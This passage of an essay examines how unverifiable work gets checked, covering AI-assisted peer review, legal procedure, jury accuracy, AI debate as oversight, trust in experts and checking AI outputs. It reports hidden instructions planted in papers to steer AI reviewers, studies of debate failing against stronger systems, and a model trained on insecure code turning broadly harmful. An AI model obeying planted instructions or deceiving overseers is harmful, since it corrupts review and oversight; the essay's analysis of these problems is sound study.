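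Many reviewers have responded to the workload by handing it to AI. At one AI conference in 2025, about 21% of the reviews were probably AI-generated, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received over 33,000 submissions in 2026, barred some reviewers from using AI. To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in each paper telling any AI to include certain phrases in its review. They checked the roughly 800 flagged reviews by hand and rejected about 500 papers that the reviewers responsible had submitted, according to the blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. Reviewers who noticed the hidden text could easily avoid detection, so the true number of violations was presumably higher.

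Such traps can also harm innocent authors. NeurIPS used a similar one in 2026. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found the hidden instructions in a paper he was reviewing and at first rejected it because he thought the authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers. Some authors have done this by hiding requests for favourable reviews in their papers.

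Other organisers use AI openly. In a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, an AI system gave reviewers private suggestions for making their reviews clearer and more specific, and 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews. In 2026, AAAI added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI reviews are better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with those of well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did about 119 articles in BMJ Open. In the other, which covered 40 manuscripts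 at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

A review that editors prefer has not necessarily found more of the errors. Repeating the BMJ trials with AI reviewers would be more informative, because the researchers would know in advance which errors the papers contained. AI reviewers also create two risks that a high average score would not reveal. One is manipulation. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that these tools can be tricked easily. The other is uniformity. An author whose good but unusual paper is rejected by an unsympathetic referee can now try another journal. If every journal used the same model, they might all reject the paper for the same bad reason, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the paper was bad.

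### Remedies

In a registered report, referees judge the question and the method before the study begins, and the journal promises to publish the result, whatever it is, if the researchers follow their plan. If all 20 laboratories with the useless drug had published this way, readers would have seen about 19 negative results alongside the positive one. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The format does not suit unplanned discoveries, and a referee who approves a plan still cannot see whether the researchers carried it out honestly.

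Journals can also have someone rerun a paper's analysis. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 67 teams that did this for 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, mainly because they could not reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and decided what to leave out. Authors have the most room to influence a result at these steps, and a referee who reads only the manuscript knows least about them.

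Rerunning the authors' code does not test whether their choices were sensible. In another recent project, about 500 researchers reanalysed the data from 100 published studies using the methods they thought best. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, but all the analysts agreed with it for only 34% of the studies, according to UOC's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions*. Journals could ask for several independent analyses of findings that governments or doctors plan to act on, but doing this for every paper would take far too much work.

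None of these analyses would reveal made-up raw data. In December 2014, Science published a study claiming that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change voters' views on same-sex marriage for months. Two graduate students at Berkeley, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, wanted to do a similar study but could not get nearly as many people to respond. They contacted the survey company that had supposedly collected the original data, which had never heard of the project. Science retracted the paper in May 2015.

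Review after publication worked in this case because two people wanted to build on the study, which gave them a practical reason to ask how its author had done it. They also asked a third party for confirmation, as an auditor would have done at the start. Most papers never get this kind of attention, so a lack of published criticism usually means only that nobody has checked.

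## Opposing advocates as a way to find the truth

Trials in Britain and America are set up so that someone has a reason to check each side's claims. Each side has a lawyer who gains by finding faults in the other side's case, and a judge or jury who gathered none of the evidence decides between them. Lawyers call this adversarial procedure. Under inquisitorial procedure, which is more common in continental Europe, the judge leads the investigation. Economists have worked out when a judge can learn the truth from two people who each want only to win, and some AI researchers hope to use the same idea to check answers that people could not reach on their own.

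### What rivals reveal about each other

Sometimes one interested party will reveal everything even without a rival. Suppose every landlord has an official certificate that rates a flat's insulation from 1 to 10, and can either show it to a tenant or withhold it. A landlord with a 10 shows it. The tenant then assumes that anyone who shows nothing has at most a 9, so landlords with a 9 show theirs too, and so on down the scale. The tenant ends up learning every rating, because she assumes that a landlord who shows nothing has a 1.

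This works only if the tenant knows that the certificates exist. A judge in a dispute over a car crash may not know that a garage had warned the driver about his brakes. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that competition can make up for a judge's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The driver won't mention the warning, but the injured cyclist's lawyer will if she knows about it. Any fact that matters helps one side or the other, so the judge doesn't have to guess what either is hiding.

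But competition is not always enough. Two companies that sell the same type of painkiller are rivals, but neither gains by telling a regulator about a side effect that both drugs share. Milgrom and Roberts found that in such cases the decision-maker may also need to be sceptical and well informed.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Someone has to find the evidence before anyone can disclose it. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) argued that two biased advocates may be better at finding it than one neutral investigator if pay can depend only on the final decision, as when a lawyer earns a fee for winning.

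In an invented example, a town has money to spend on its east side, its west side or both equally. There may be evidence that the east needs it more, and separate evidence that the west does. Searching for either piece of evidence takes €1,200 worth of work and succeeds 40% of the time. If the town sees evidence for only one side, that side gets the money. If it sees evidence for both or neither, it splits the money equally.

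A neutral investigator who gets a bonus only when the town favours one side has little reason to do both searches. Once she has found evidence for the east, evidence for the west would restore the equal split and lose her the bonus. Her chance of a bonus is 40% with one search and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% with both. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least €1,200 / 0.08 = €15,000. An advocate for the east has no chance of a bonus unless she searches, and a 24% chance if she does, so a bonus of €5,000 is enough.

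| | One investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bonus that gets both searches done | €15,000 | €5,000 each |
| Chance of paying it | 48% | 24% each |
| Average cost to the town | €7,200 | €2,400 |

If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would get the investigator to do both searches. But opposing advocates lose their advantage if the town can judge the evidence well enough to pay for it directly, or if the investigator would do a thorough job for a fixed salary.

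A single investigator who cares about the decision can also have less reason to investigate when someone may overrule her. In *Information Acquisition*, Stephenson (2011) gives the example of an agency that sets a safety rule's strictness from 0 to 100 and wants it to match the level of risk. The agency scores 100 if the rule matches and loses a point for each point of difference. Without research, it chooses 50 and scores 75 on average, so research is worth 25 points to it. Now suppose a legislature sees all the agency's evidence and sets the rule 10 points lower than the agency would like. The agency scores 90 with research and 74 without, so research is worth only 16 points. Stephenson adds that oversight can instead make research more valuable to the agency if the two would agree once the facts were clear.

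In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin modeled an arbitrator who is on average as well informed as the parties, and found that the adversarial procedure was still better than the inquisitorial one. This is because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence, and treat that party's silence as a sign that the evidence would hurt its case.

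### What has to be true for this to work

The case for advocates relies on three assumptions that real trials often fail to meet:

1. The parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it.
2. They have similar means to search for it.
3. A false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

Forgery and lies are a serious problem in criminal trials. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that perjury or false accusation contributed to 64.7% of recorded American exonerations and official misconduct to 61.6%, with many cases involving both. These figures show that a defence lawyer may fail to expose a lie despite having every reason to, but they cover only overturned convictions, so they do not measure how often witnesses lie in ordinary trials.

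Economists call a report cheap talk when the judge cannot verify any of the evidence behind it. Stephenson describes a scientist, known to favour regulation, who reports on a product's dangers to a more conservative policymaker. The policymaker expects exaggeration and discounts the report, so even an honest warning may have no effect. The scientist then has little reason to do the research. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2020) studies an intermediate case in which parties can distort evidence at a cost. A party testifies only when the evidence strongly favours it, and even then it exaggerates.

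Unequal resources can decide a case that ought to be a draw. Suppose evidence exists for both sides of the town, and the west's advocate finds it 40% of the time, but the east's advocate can afford only a quick search that succeeds 10% of the time. The town sees evidence for the west alone in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of cases and for the east alone in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The west gets all the money six times as often as the east, although its claim is no better.

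Lawyers expose false claims mainly by cross-examining the other side's witnesses. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called this "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The legal scholar John Langbein dismissed this as "nothing more than an article of faith". Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, quote both and test the idea in a model where a cross-examiner tries to show that a witness has held something back, and where some honest witnesses fail the questioning.

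In their model, cross-examination alone does not reduce the number of wrong decisions on a given body of evidence, because fewer dishonest parties win but more honest ones lose. Both sides also investigate less, which makes decisions worse overall. Errors on a given body of evidence do fall if the witness's own lawyer may then ask further questions, because an honest witness can explain an answer that sounded bad. Parties may still investigate less, so the net effect is uncertain.

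A judge must also be able to tell which side has the better argument. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a trial in which everyone has the same evidence and each side offers an interpretation of it. If the court always picks the more likely interpretation, both sides have to offer the most likely one, because an opponent could beat any exaggeration with a smaller one.

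If a court sometimes accepts the less accurate claim, both sides have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the evidence best supports damages of €1 million, but the plaintiff's expert says €3 million and the defendant's says €500,000. If the court picks the plaintiff's figure 40% of the time and the defendant's the rest of the time, the average award is €1.5 million. Froeb and colleagues found that this bias favours the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court becomes a better judge or as there is more evidence.

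### Courts that investigate for themselves

A German judge reads the case file before a criminal trial and questions the witnesses, and the parties' lawyers can then add questions. The judge can also appoint an expert who works for neither side. This makes a poor defendant less dependent on what his lawyer can afford but more dependent on the judge, who may form a theory early and then look less hard for evidence against it.

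The economist Palumbo argues that procedure should fit the rest of the legal system. In her model, strict rules give a judge less freedom to adapt to the case, but they make it safe to leave the search for evidence to one unbiased investigator. This may explain why inquisitorial procedure is more common in countries that rely on detailed legal codes. The better combination of rules and procedure depends on how likely a search is to find anything.

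There is little direct evidence about which procedure gets more cases right. In a 1973 experiment, Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker had law students act as investigators who could pay to uncover facts about a case. Students who represented one party searched harder than neutral students when the early facts went against their client. This extra searching made one-sided cases look more evenly balanced than they were, which weakens it as an argument for advocates.

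### Estimating accuracy without knowing the right verdicts

Nobody knows the correct verdict in most trials. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2007) shows that a second opinion on each case, such as the judge's, is still enough to estimate how often juries are right.

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago asked 555 judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal jury trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2004) reports the results, counting half of the hung juries as acquittals and half as convictions.

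| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 14% | 3% |
| Judge would convict | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. Suppose each is right with probability *p*, and that they make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, which has probability *p*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². So

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.78, which gives *p* = (1 + √(2 × 0.78 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.87.

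On these assumptions, juries were right about 87% of the time. The equation has another solution, 13%, because two people who are nearly always wrong also agree. Choosing 87% means assuming courts do better than a coin toss. Spencer left out trials with hung juries, which raises agreement to 80% and estimated accuracy to 89%.

The assumption that judge and jury err independently is doubtful, because they hear the same witnesses. If a convincing liar fools both in one trial in ten, and they err independently in the rest, 78% agreement implies an accuracy of only 77%. Spencer therefore treats the simple estimate as an upper limit, provided judges are at least as accurate as juries.

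Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the study with about 300 trials from 2000–01 and found that judges and juries agreed in 75% of them. The rate was 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in the Phoenix area, but only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. The Bronx and Washington courts may have tried more doubtful cases. Judges were again more willing than juries to convict, mainly because juries wanted stronger evidence.

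For 271 of these later trials, Spencer also fitted a model that used the judge's and jurors' ratings of the evidence to estimate each type of mistake.

| | Convicts someone not guilty | Acquits someone guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | 25% | 14% |
| Judge | 37% | 2% |

In this model, about 10% of the people juries convicted were not guilty. That figure is very uncertain. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the model still assumes that judge and jury err independently once the strength of the evidence is taken into account. The model may also count a guilty defendant as "not guilty" if the evidence against him was weak. Spencer says the estimates justify only further studies.

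Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) estimated wrongful convictions in a different way, using the unusual attention that lawyers and courts give to people who may be executed. Of 7,482 people sentenced to death by American courts between 1973 and 2004, 1.6% had been exonerated by the end of 2004. But many others had left death row because a court reduced their sentence to life in prison, and after that few people looked for new evidence in their cases. Gross and colleagues estimated that at least 4.1% of the whole group would have been exonerated if they had all stayed under threat of execution. They consider this a cautious estimate of the share who were innocent, since some innocent people never prove it.

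Like the estimate of hidden fraud based on Arthur Andersen's former clients, this method compares closely examined cases with the rest. It is more convincing than the agreement method because it does not assume that judges and juries err independently. But murder trials that end in a death sentence are rare and atypical, so 4.1% may be too high or too low for burglary or assault.

### Debate between AI systems

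In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a human judges which has been more truthful and useful. Developers would train both systems to win. Irving and colleagues hoped honesty would be the best strategy, because it should be harder to lie than to refute a lie.

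Debate helps the judge because she needs to check only the point on which it ends. Suppose system A claims that 1,024 invoices add up to €5 million, and system B says they don't.

1. A has to state a total for each half of the invoices, and the two totals must add up to €5 million.
2. If the claim is false, at least one of these totals is wrong. B points to a wrong one.
3. A splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one invoice remains.
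4. The judge compares A's figure for that invoice with the invoice itself.

This takes ten rounds, and the judge reads one invoice instead of 1,024. If A's claim is true, every figure matches and B loses. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge could in principle settle any question a computer can answer using a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Interactive proofs can settle the same class of questions. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels chosen by two debaters.

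### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

B can win the invoice debate by adding up each half and seeing which total is wrong. Most arguments are harder to break down. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020, after people had practised debating physics questions. A dishonest debater could make a long argument whose conclusion the honest debater knew to be false, although neither could say which step was wrong. If one step in a thousand is faulty and B has to pick one at random, the judge will almost certainly see a sound step and side with A. The judge can't take B's word that the argument contains a mistake, because B could say the same about a correct argument.

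Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true and does not have to find the mistake. The prover can then challenge a probability that seems wrong, and the debate continues on that point.

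Suppose the estimator gives each of the thousand steps a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%, so the argument does not establish its conclusion. If a prover doesn't know where the flaw is, they have no good way to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

But a correct thousand-step argument could get the same response. So the proof that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent applies only when small changes in the estimates would not change the conclusion. Many mathematical proofs and legal arguments depend on every step, and would have to be restructured so that they don't.

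The estimator also needs to give sensible probabilities, which language models do not always do in a debate. Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen (2025) asked models to rate their own chances of winning as they debated each other. The average was 73% at the start and 83% by the end, although the two sides' true chances must average 50%. Prasad and Nguyen tested ordinary models that had not been trained as estimators, and such training might correct this.

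### What the experiments found

Early experiments tested debate on reading comprehension questions. Debaters could read a long story that the judge could not, so the judge had to rely on them when choosing between two answers. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

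In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges got 88% of answers right and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help, which is close to guessing. But the debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine, so forging evidence was nearly impossible.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models judging stronger ones. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single consultant who had to defend a randomly chosen answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, the comparison with judges working alone gave mixed results. This suggests that much of the earlier benefit came from giving the judge facts,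 and less from helping the judge follow difficult reasoning.

Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a harder case: claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which human judges often have strong opinions. People judged the claims after hearing from either two opposed AI advisers or one. Debate improved accuracy by 4–10% compared with a single adviser. On COVID-19, accuracy improved by 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy overall, about the same as an ordinary AI judge at 69.8%. AI judges told to adopt a human-like character reached 78.5%.

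Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a stronger AI system. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess and assumed a 400-point gap, at which the stronger chess player scores about 91%. The overseer succeeded in an estimated 51.7% of debates, but in no more than 13.5% of cases in three other games, including one about finding a hidden flaw in computer code. Debate therefore seems to protect the weaker side unusually well, but an overseer that fails nearly half the time is still a poor safeguard.

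### What a win leaves open

A court can follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually wins if her claim is more likely true than not. If a judge correctly rates a hundred claims as 60% likely and upholds them all, about forty defendants will be held liable for something they did not do. In a criminal trial the standard is much higher, so an acquittal may mean only that the prosecution could not prove its case.

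Researchers can score a debate between AI systems because they chose questions with known answers. People would most want to use debate on questions nobody has answered, where they could not count the judge's mistakes. They could compare the verdicts of several judges, as Spencer did, but judges who heard the same misleading argument would tend to make the same mistake. If judges favour confident or well-written arguments, training systems to win debates will also make them better at persuading people of false claims.

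Debate can't supply evidence that neither side has. Two AI systems could argue about whether sanctions would get a neighbouring state to negotiate. But if the answer depends on a decision its leaders won't make until next spring, the judge can learn only which system argued better.

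## Relying on experts whose work cannot be checked

A minister who hears two specialists argue about sanctions may be unable to tell which is right, but she still has to decide. Most people are in her position about most of what they believe. Few people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have read a study that shows it. Philosophers disagree about what makes such beliefs reasonable.

### Hardwig's argument

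Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can be justified in believing something without having any evidence that it is true. On this view, a patient can be justified in believing that her irregular heartbeat is harmless because a cardiologist told her so.

1. The cardiologist has evidence, such as a recording of her heartbeat and studies of similar patients.
2. The patient doesn't have this evidence, and might not understand it if she did.
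3. She does have good reason to think that the cardiologist has done the work needed to find out.
4. If that were not enough to make her belief rational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.
5. Since that is absurd, her belief is rational.

Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient can raise an objection with her cardiologist, but only someone with the cardiologist's training can tell whether it is sound. She may have to accept that it is unsound even though it still seems right to her. If she asks other doctors about the cardiologist, she is relying on them instead.

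Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows the result.

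He accepted that people may reject an expert's opinion if the expert has a stake in the matter, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thought these faults mattered less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments and will discover anyone who is biased.

The main objection is that Hardwig made trust in experts sound more helpless than it is. In a later paper he called it "blind". Goldman replied in *Experts* (2001) that outsiders can often find evidence about who is reliable. A juror who did not see a crime can still learn whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Such evidence matters most when experts disagree, because the advice to defer to experts doesn't help someone decide which expert to believe.

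### Choosing between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that an outsider could use:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
2. how many other experts agree with each side
3. what other experts think of the two, including their formal qualifications
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

In June 1987 the BBC Wales programme "Heart Surgery – The Second Class Service" criticised children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English hospital. According to the Bristol Inquiry, two surgeons and two cardiologists from the hospital rejected the criticisms and wrote to a committee of the Royal College of Physicians that their results were "at least equal" to those of other children's units. The inquiry later concluded that 30 to 35 children who died after heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 would probably have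 survived elsewhere, as Dyer (2001) reported in *Bristol inquiry condemns hospital's “club culture”*. Those deaths do not show that the doctors were wrong in 1987, but a parent choosing a hospital in 1991 needed to know whether to believe them.

Listening to the arguments would not have helped this parent much. Goldman suggests that an outsider who can't judge the technical claims can at least notice whether one side keeps answering objections that the other can't answer. But surgeons know more medicine than journalists do, and would probably sound more convincing whether or not their results were good. If they had said their patients were unusually ill, a parent could not have checked.

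Four doctors signed the letter, but the last three signatures probably added little evidence, because doctors in the same unit share information and loyalties. Suppose the parent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the unit's results are normal. Suppose also that a doctor there would call them normal 90% of the time if they were, and 30% of the time if they were not. One such statement raises the parent's estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If all four doctors reached their views independently, each statement would triple the odds, and the estimate would rise to about 99%. But if the other three would sign anything the first one wrote, the estimate should stay at 75%. It should also stay there if each of them signs 80% of such letters whether or not they are true. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds weight only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when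 the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Checking qualifications can expose an impostor, but it does little to separate good hospitals from bad ones, because their consultants have passed much the same examinations. Goldman treats qualifications as another form of agreement, because examiners pass people who have mastered the methods the examiners believe in. If a whole field is mistaken, its diplomas go to people who have learned the mistake. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had much less expertise than their credentials implied.

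An outsider can more easily discover experts' interests. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap could arise because companies fund studies they expect to go well. The Bristol doctors had an obvious interest in defending their unit, but doctors at an excellent unit would have the same interest, and broadcasters gain from an alarming story. If every expert in a field depends on the same source of money, an outsider has nobody more neutral to turn to.

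Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when she makes it, but they can see on the day whether it was right. They can also tell whether a child survived an operation. Unlike agreement and qualifications, this evidence doesn't depend on what other experts believe, so it remains useful even if they all share the same sources and interests.

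Evidence from an expert's results can take a long time to build up. Suppose that 10% of babies die after a certain operation at a typical hospital, and that one unit performs it 20 times a year. If the unit is as good as the rest, it would average two deaths a year but have a 13% chance of four or more, so four deaths in one year would be weak evidence against it. Twenty deaths in 100 operations would be strong evidence, because a typical unit would do that badly only about once in 500 times. By then five years would have passed, and about ten more babies would have died than at a typical hospital.

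Someone also has to allow for how ill the patients were. According to a government statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2001), the Bristol report found that the severity of the cases did not explain the extra deaths, but this finding came years after the parents had made their choices.

### O'Neill and Nguyen on making experts accountable

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a series of BBC lectures that trying to hold experts to account by measuring and publishing their results can make them less trustworthy. In the excerpts published as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), she says that officials choose indicators because they are easy to measure and control, although everyone involved knows these are poor substitutes for good work. Professionals have to meet the indicators to keep their funding, so a school, for example, has a reason to pick the examination board with the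 easiest papers. The public then blames the professionals for doing what the system rewards.

O'Neill also doubts that openness makes people honest. A head teacher who knows that anyone may read a reference is likely to write a bland one. O'Neill proposes "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain their successes and failures to independent people who have the time and experience to judge them.

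The English ambulance services that altered their response times support O'Neill's point about incentives. Her claim that accountability has damaged public trust is weaker. She points out that people reported less trust as monitoring increased, but she also argues that such polls are poor evidence of trust, because people keep using the hospitals they claim to distrust. That makes the polls poor evidence that monitoring has reduced trust. In a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she said that research on which forms of accountability make people more trustworthy would be far more useful than surveys of trust.

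In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks O'Neill understated the harm of making experts explain themselves to the public. O'Neill argues that these experts go on acting for their real reasons and invent others for show. Nguyen argues that they may instead stop acting on any reason that outsiders can't follow. An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that a baby is getting worse before any instrument shows it. If she has to justify every call to a doctor with a reading, she may wait for one. People rely on experts to notice things that others miss, and this kind of openness can take that skill away.

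Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, an American organisation that for years rated charities largely by how little they spent on administration. Donors could easily understand this measure, and charities competed to do well on it. Some cut so many staff that they became less effective. A charity that employs an engineer to inspect its wells can score worse on such a measure than one that never inspects them.

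Nguyen accepts that openness also exposes bias, error and corruption, and he doesn't think there is a painless solution. He favours close scrutiny where experts are likely to be corrupt and their overseers are careful and well informed. He also thinks showing information to other experts does less harm than showing it to the general public.

### The cost of leaving experts alone

Bristol shows what can happen without such scrutiny. Dyer reported that the death rate for babies under one was probably double the rate for England as a whole, and that about a third of the children who had open-heart surgery received less than adequate care. Death rates fell in the rest of the country but not in Bristol. According to Hansard, the report described a closed world in which a few people held too much power, and a "club culture" in which staff neither identified nor solved problems. People did raise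 concerns, but years passed before anyone took them seriously. Hardwig expected experts to detect biased or dishonest colleagues, but this safeguard depends on experts being willing to look and on somebody acting on what they find.

The inquiry's chairman, Ian Kennedy, recommended that hospitals be licensed and have to show every five years that their success rates and other standards were acceptable, according to The Irish Times' *Up to 35 babies at hospital died `unnecessarily'*. Regular comparison with other hospitals would probably have saved lives at Bristol, although a death rate is the kind of simple indicator that O'Neill distrusts, and surgeons could improve theirs by refusing the sickest children. Heart surgeons from elsewhere could have read the figures and allowed for difficult cases, which fits both O'Neill's proposal and Nguyen's preference for scrutiny by other experts. Bristol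 shows that good qualifications and the respect of colleagues are not enough to stop discretion from hiding bad work, though one hospital can't show how often that happens.

### What institutions use instead of checking

Institutions that cannot check work directly have several other ways to protect themselves.

Selection and training are the basis of what Ouchi called clan control. They work if the training produces real skill that people keep. They fail when nobody compares graduates' later results with those of untrained people, because a useless course can then award diplomas indefinitely.

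Professional norms, such as a doctor's duty to put patients first, can govern work that nobody else sees. According to O'Neill, codes of conduct and declarations of interests can help outsiders judge whom to trust. Norms are strongest when members of a profession care what their colleagues think of them and those colleagues see enough of their work to judge it. They fail when loyalty to colleagues becomes stronger than the duty to clients.

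Reputation gives people a reason to do good work even if they don't care about their clients. Suppose a roofer can save €3,000 by using cheap material that will leak in a few years. If discovery would cost him €40,000 in future business, cheating pays if the chance of discovery is below 7.5%. So reputation works only if some customers eventually find out. It gives little incentive to a roofer who is about to retire, or to any expert whose mistakes look like bad luck.

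Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause if the victim can prove in court what happened. It also works poorly when the possible harm exceeds everything the responsible party owns. Suppose a company worth €10 million runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing €1 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 million, but the company can lose only €10 million, so its expected loss is €10,000. It would save money by skipping a €50,000 precaution that would eliminate the risk. Governments can reduce this problem by requiring insurance, since the insurer then has a reason to inspect the company.

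A warranty can reveal quality before anything goes wrong. Suppose 5% of good boilers and 50% of bad ones fail within ten years, and a replacement costs €2,000. A ten-year warranty then costs the maker of good boilers an average of €100 per sale and the maker of bad ones €1,000. Buyers can therefore take a long warranty as a sign of quality, if they expect the company to survive that long. This works because both sides can easily agree that a boiler has broken. A foreign ministry could not offer a useful warranty on its advice, because the two sides would never agree on whether the advice had failed.

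People don't need to trust experts as much if they can reverse a decision. A minister who doubts her advisers could impose sanctions for six months and require a new vote to extend them. This works if bad effects appear within six months and she is willing to admit a mistake, but it doesn't protect her against a war that starts in the fourth month. Surgeons can't undo an operation, but doctors can stop sending patients to a hospital. At Bristol, doctors needed reliable figures much earlier to know that they should stop sending patients there.

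### Whether AI systems or their makers can fill the role

Reputation, liability and warranties work only if the trusted party has something to lose. Training and professional norms depend on a character stable enough that someone who behaved well under supervision will probably behave well without it. Keeping a decision reversible requires neither, but a skilled adviser with bad intentions might hide the damage until it is too late to reverse the decision.

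The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on an AI system but cannot properly trust it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. On this view, trust has to rest on the people who build and use it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued that if advanced AI systems could own property and make enforceable contracts, they would gain from continued trade with people and have less reason to attack them. The proposal assumes that an AI has lasting goals and expects to gain more from trade than from taking what it wants, both of which are hard for an outsider to establish.

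An AI's character may also be less stable than a professional's. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws that it did not disclose. The retrained model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. A surgeon who learned one bad technique would probably not start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. A model's good record may therefore be poor evidence of how it will behave after its developer retrains it, even if the change seems small.

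AI companies have a lot to lose, including customers and investors, but like the company worth €10 million, they cannot lose more than they have. Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary damages would not deter disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. He proposed that when an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. This would make companies pay while they still can, but it works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can estimate how much worse they could have been.

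Companies and governments can also try to earn trust by explaining how their systems reach decisions. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that the usual kinds of explanation promise to give individuals more power but create new forms of dependence among the public, officials and AI experts. If an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, she may receive a detailed account of how it works and still need an expert to tell her whether the account is accurate, much as Hardwig's patient can check one doctor only by relying on another.

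## Checking the outputs of AI systems

People don't need to trust an AI system if its output is as easy to check as Cole's two factors. How safely they can use an AI they don't trust therefore depends largely on what they ask it for.

### Six kinds of output

| Output | Usual check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof assistant checks every step | The formal theorem is true | Whether the theorem matches the original claim |
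| Code with tests | A program runs the tests | The code works in the tested cases | Other cases, and whether anyone can maintain the code |
| Factual claim with a source | A reader opens the source | The source supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and what other sources report |
| Forecast | Someone waits and keeps score | How accurate many past forecasts were | Whether a particular new forecast is sensible |
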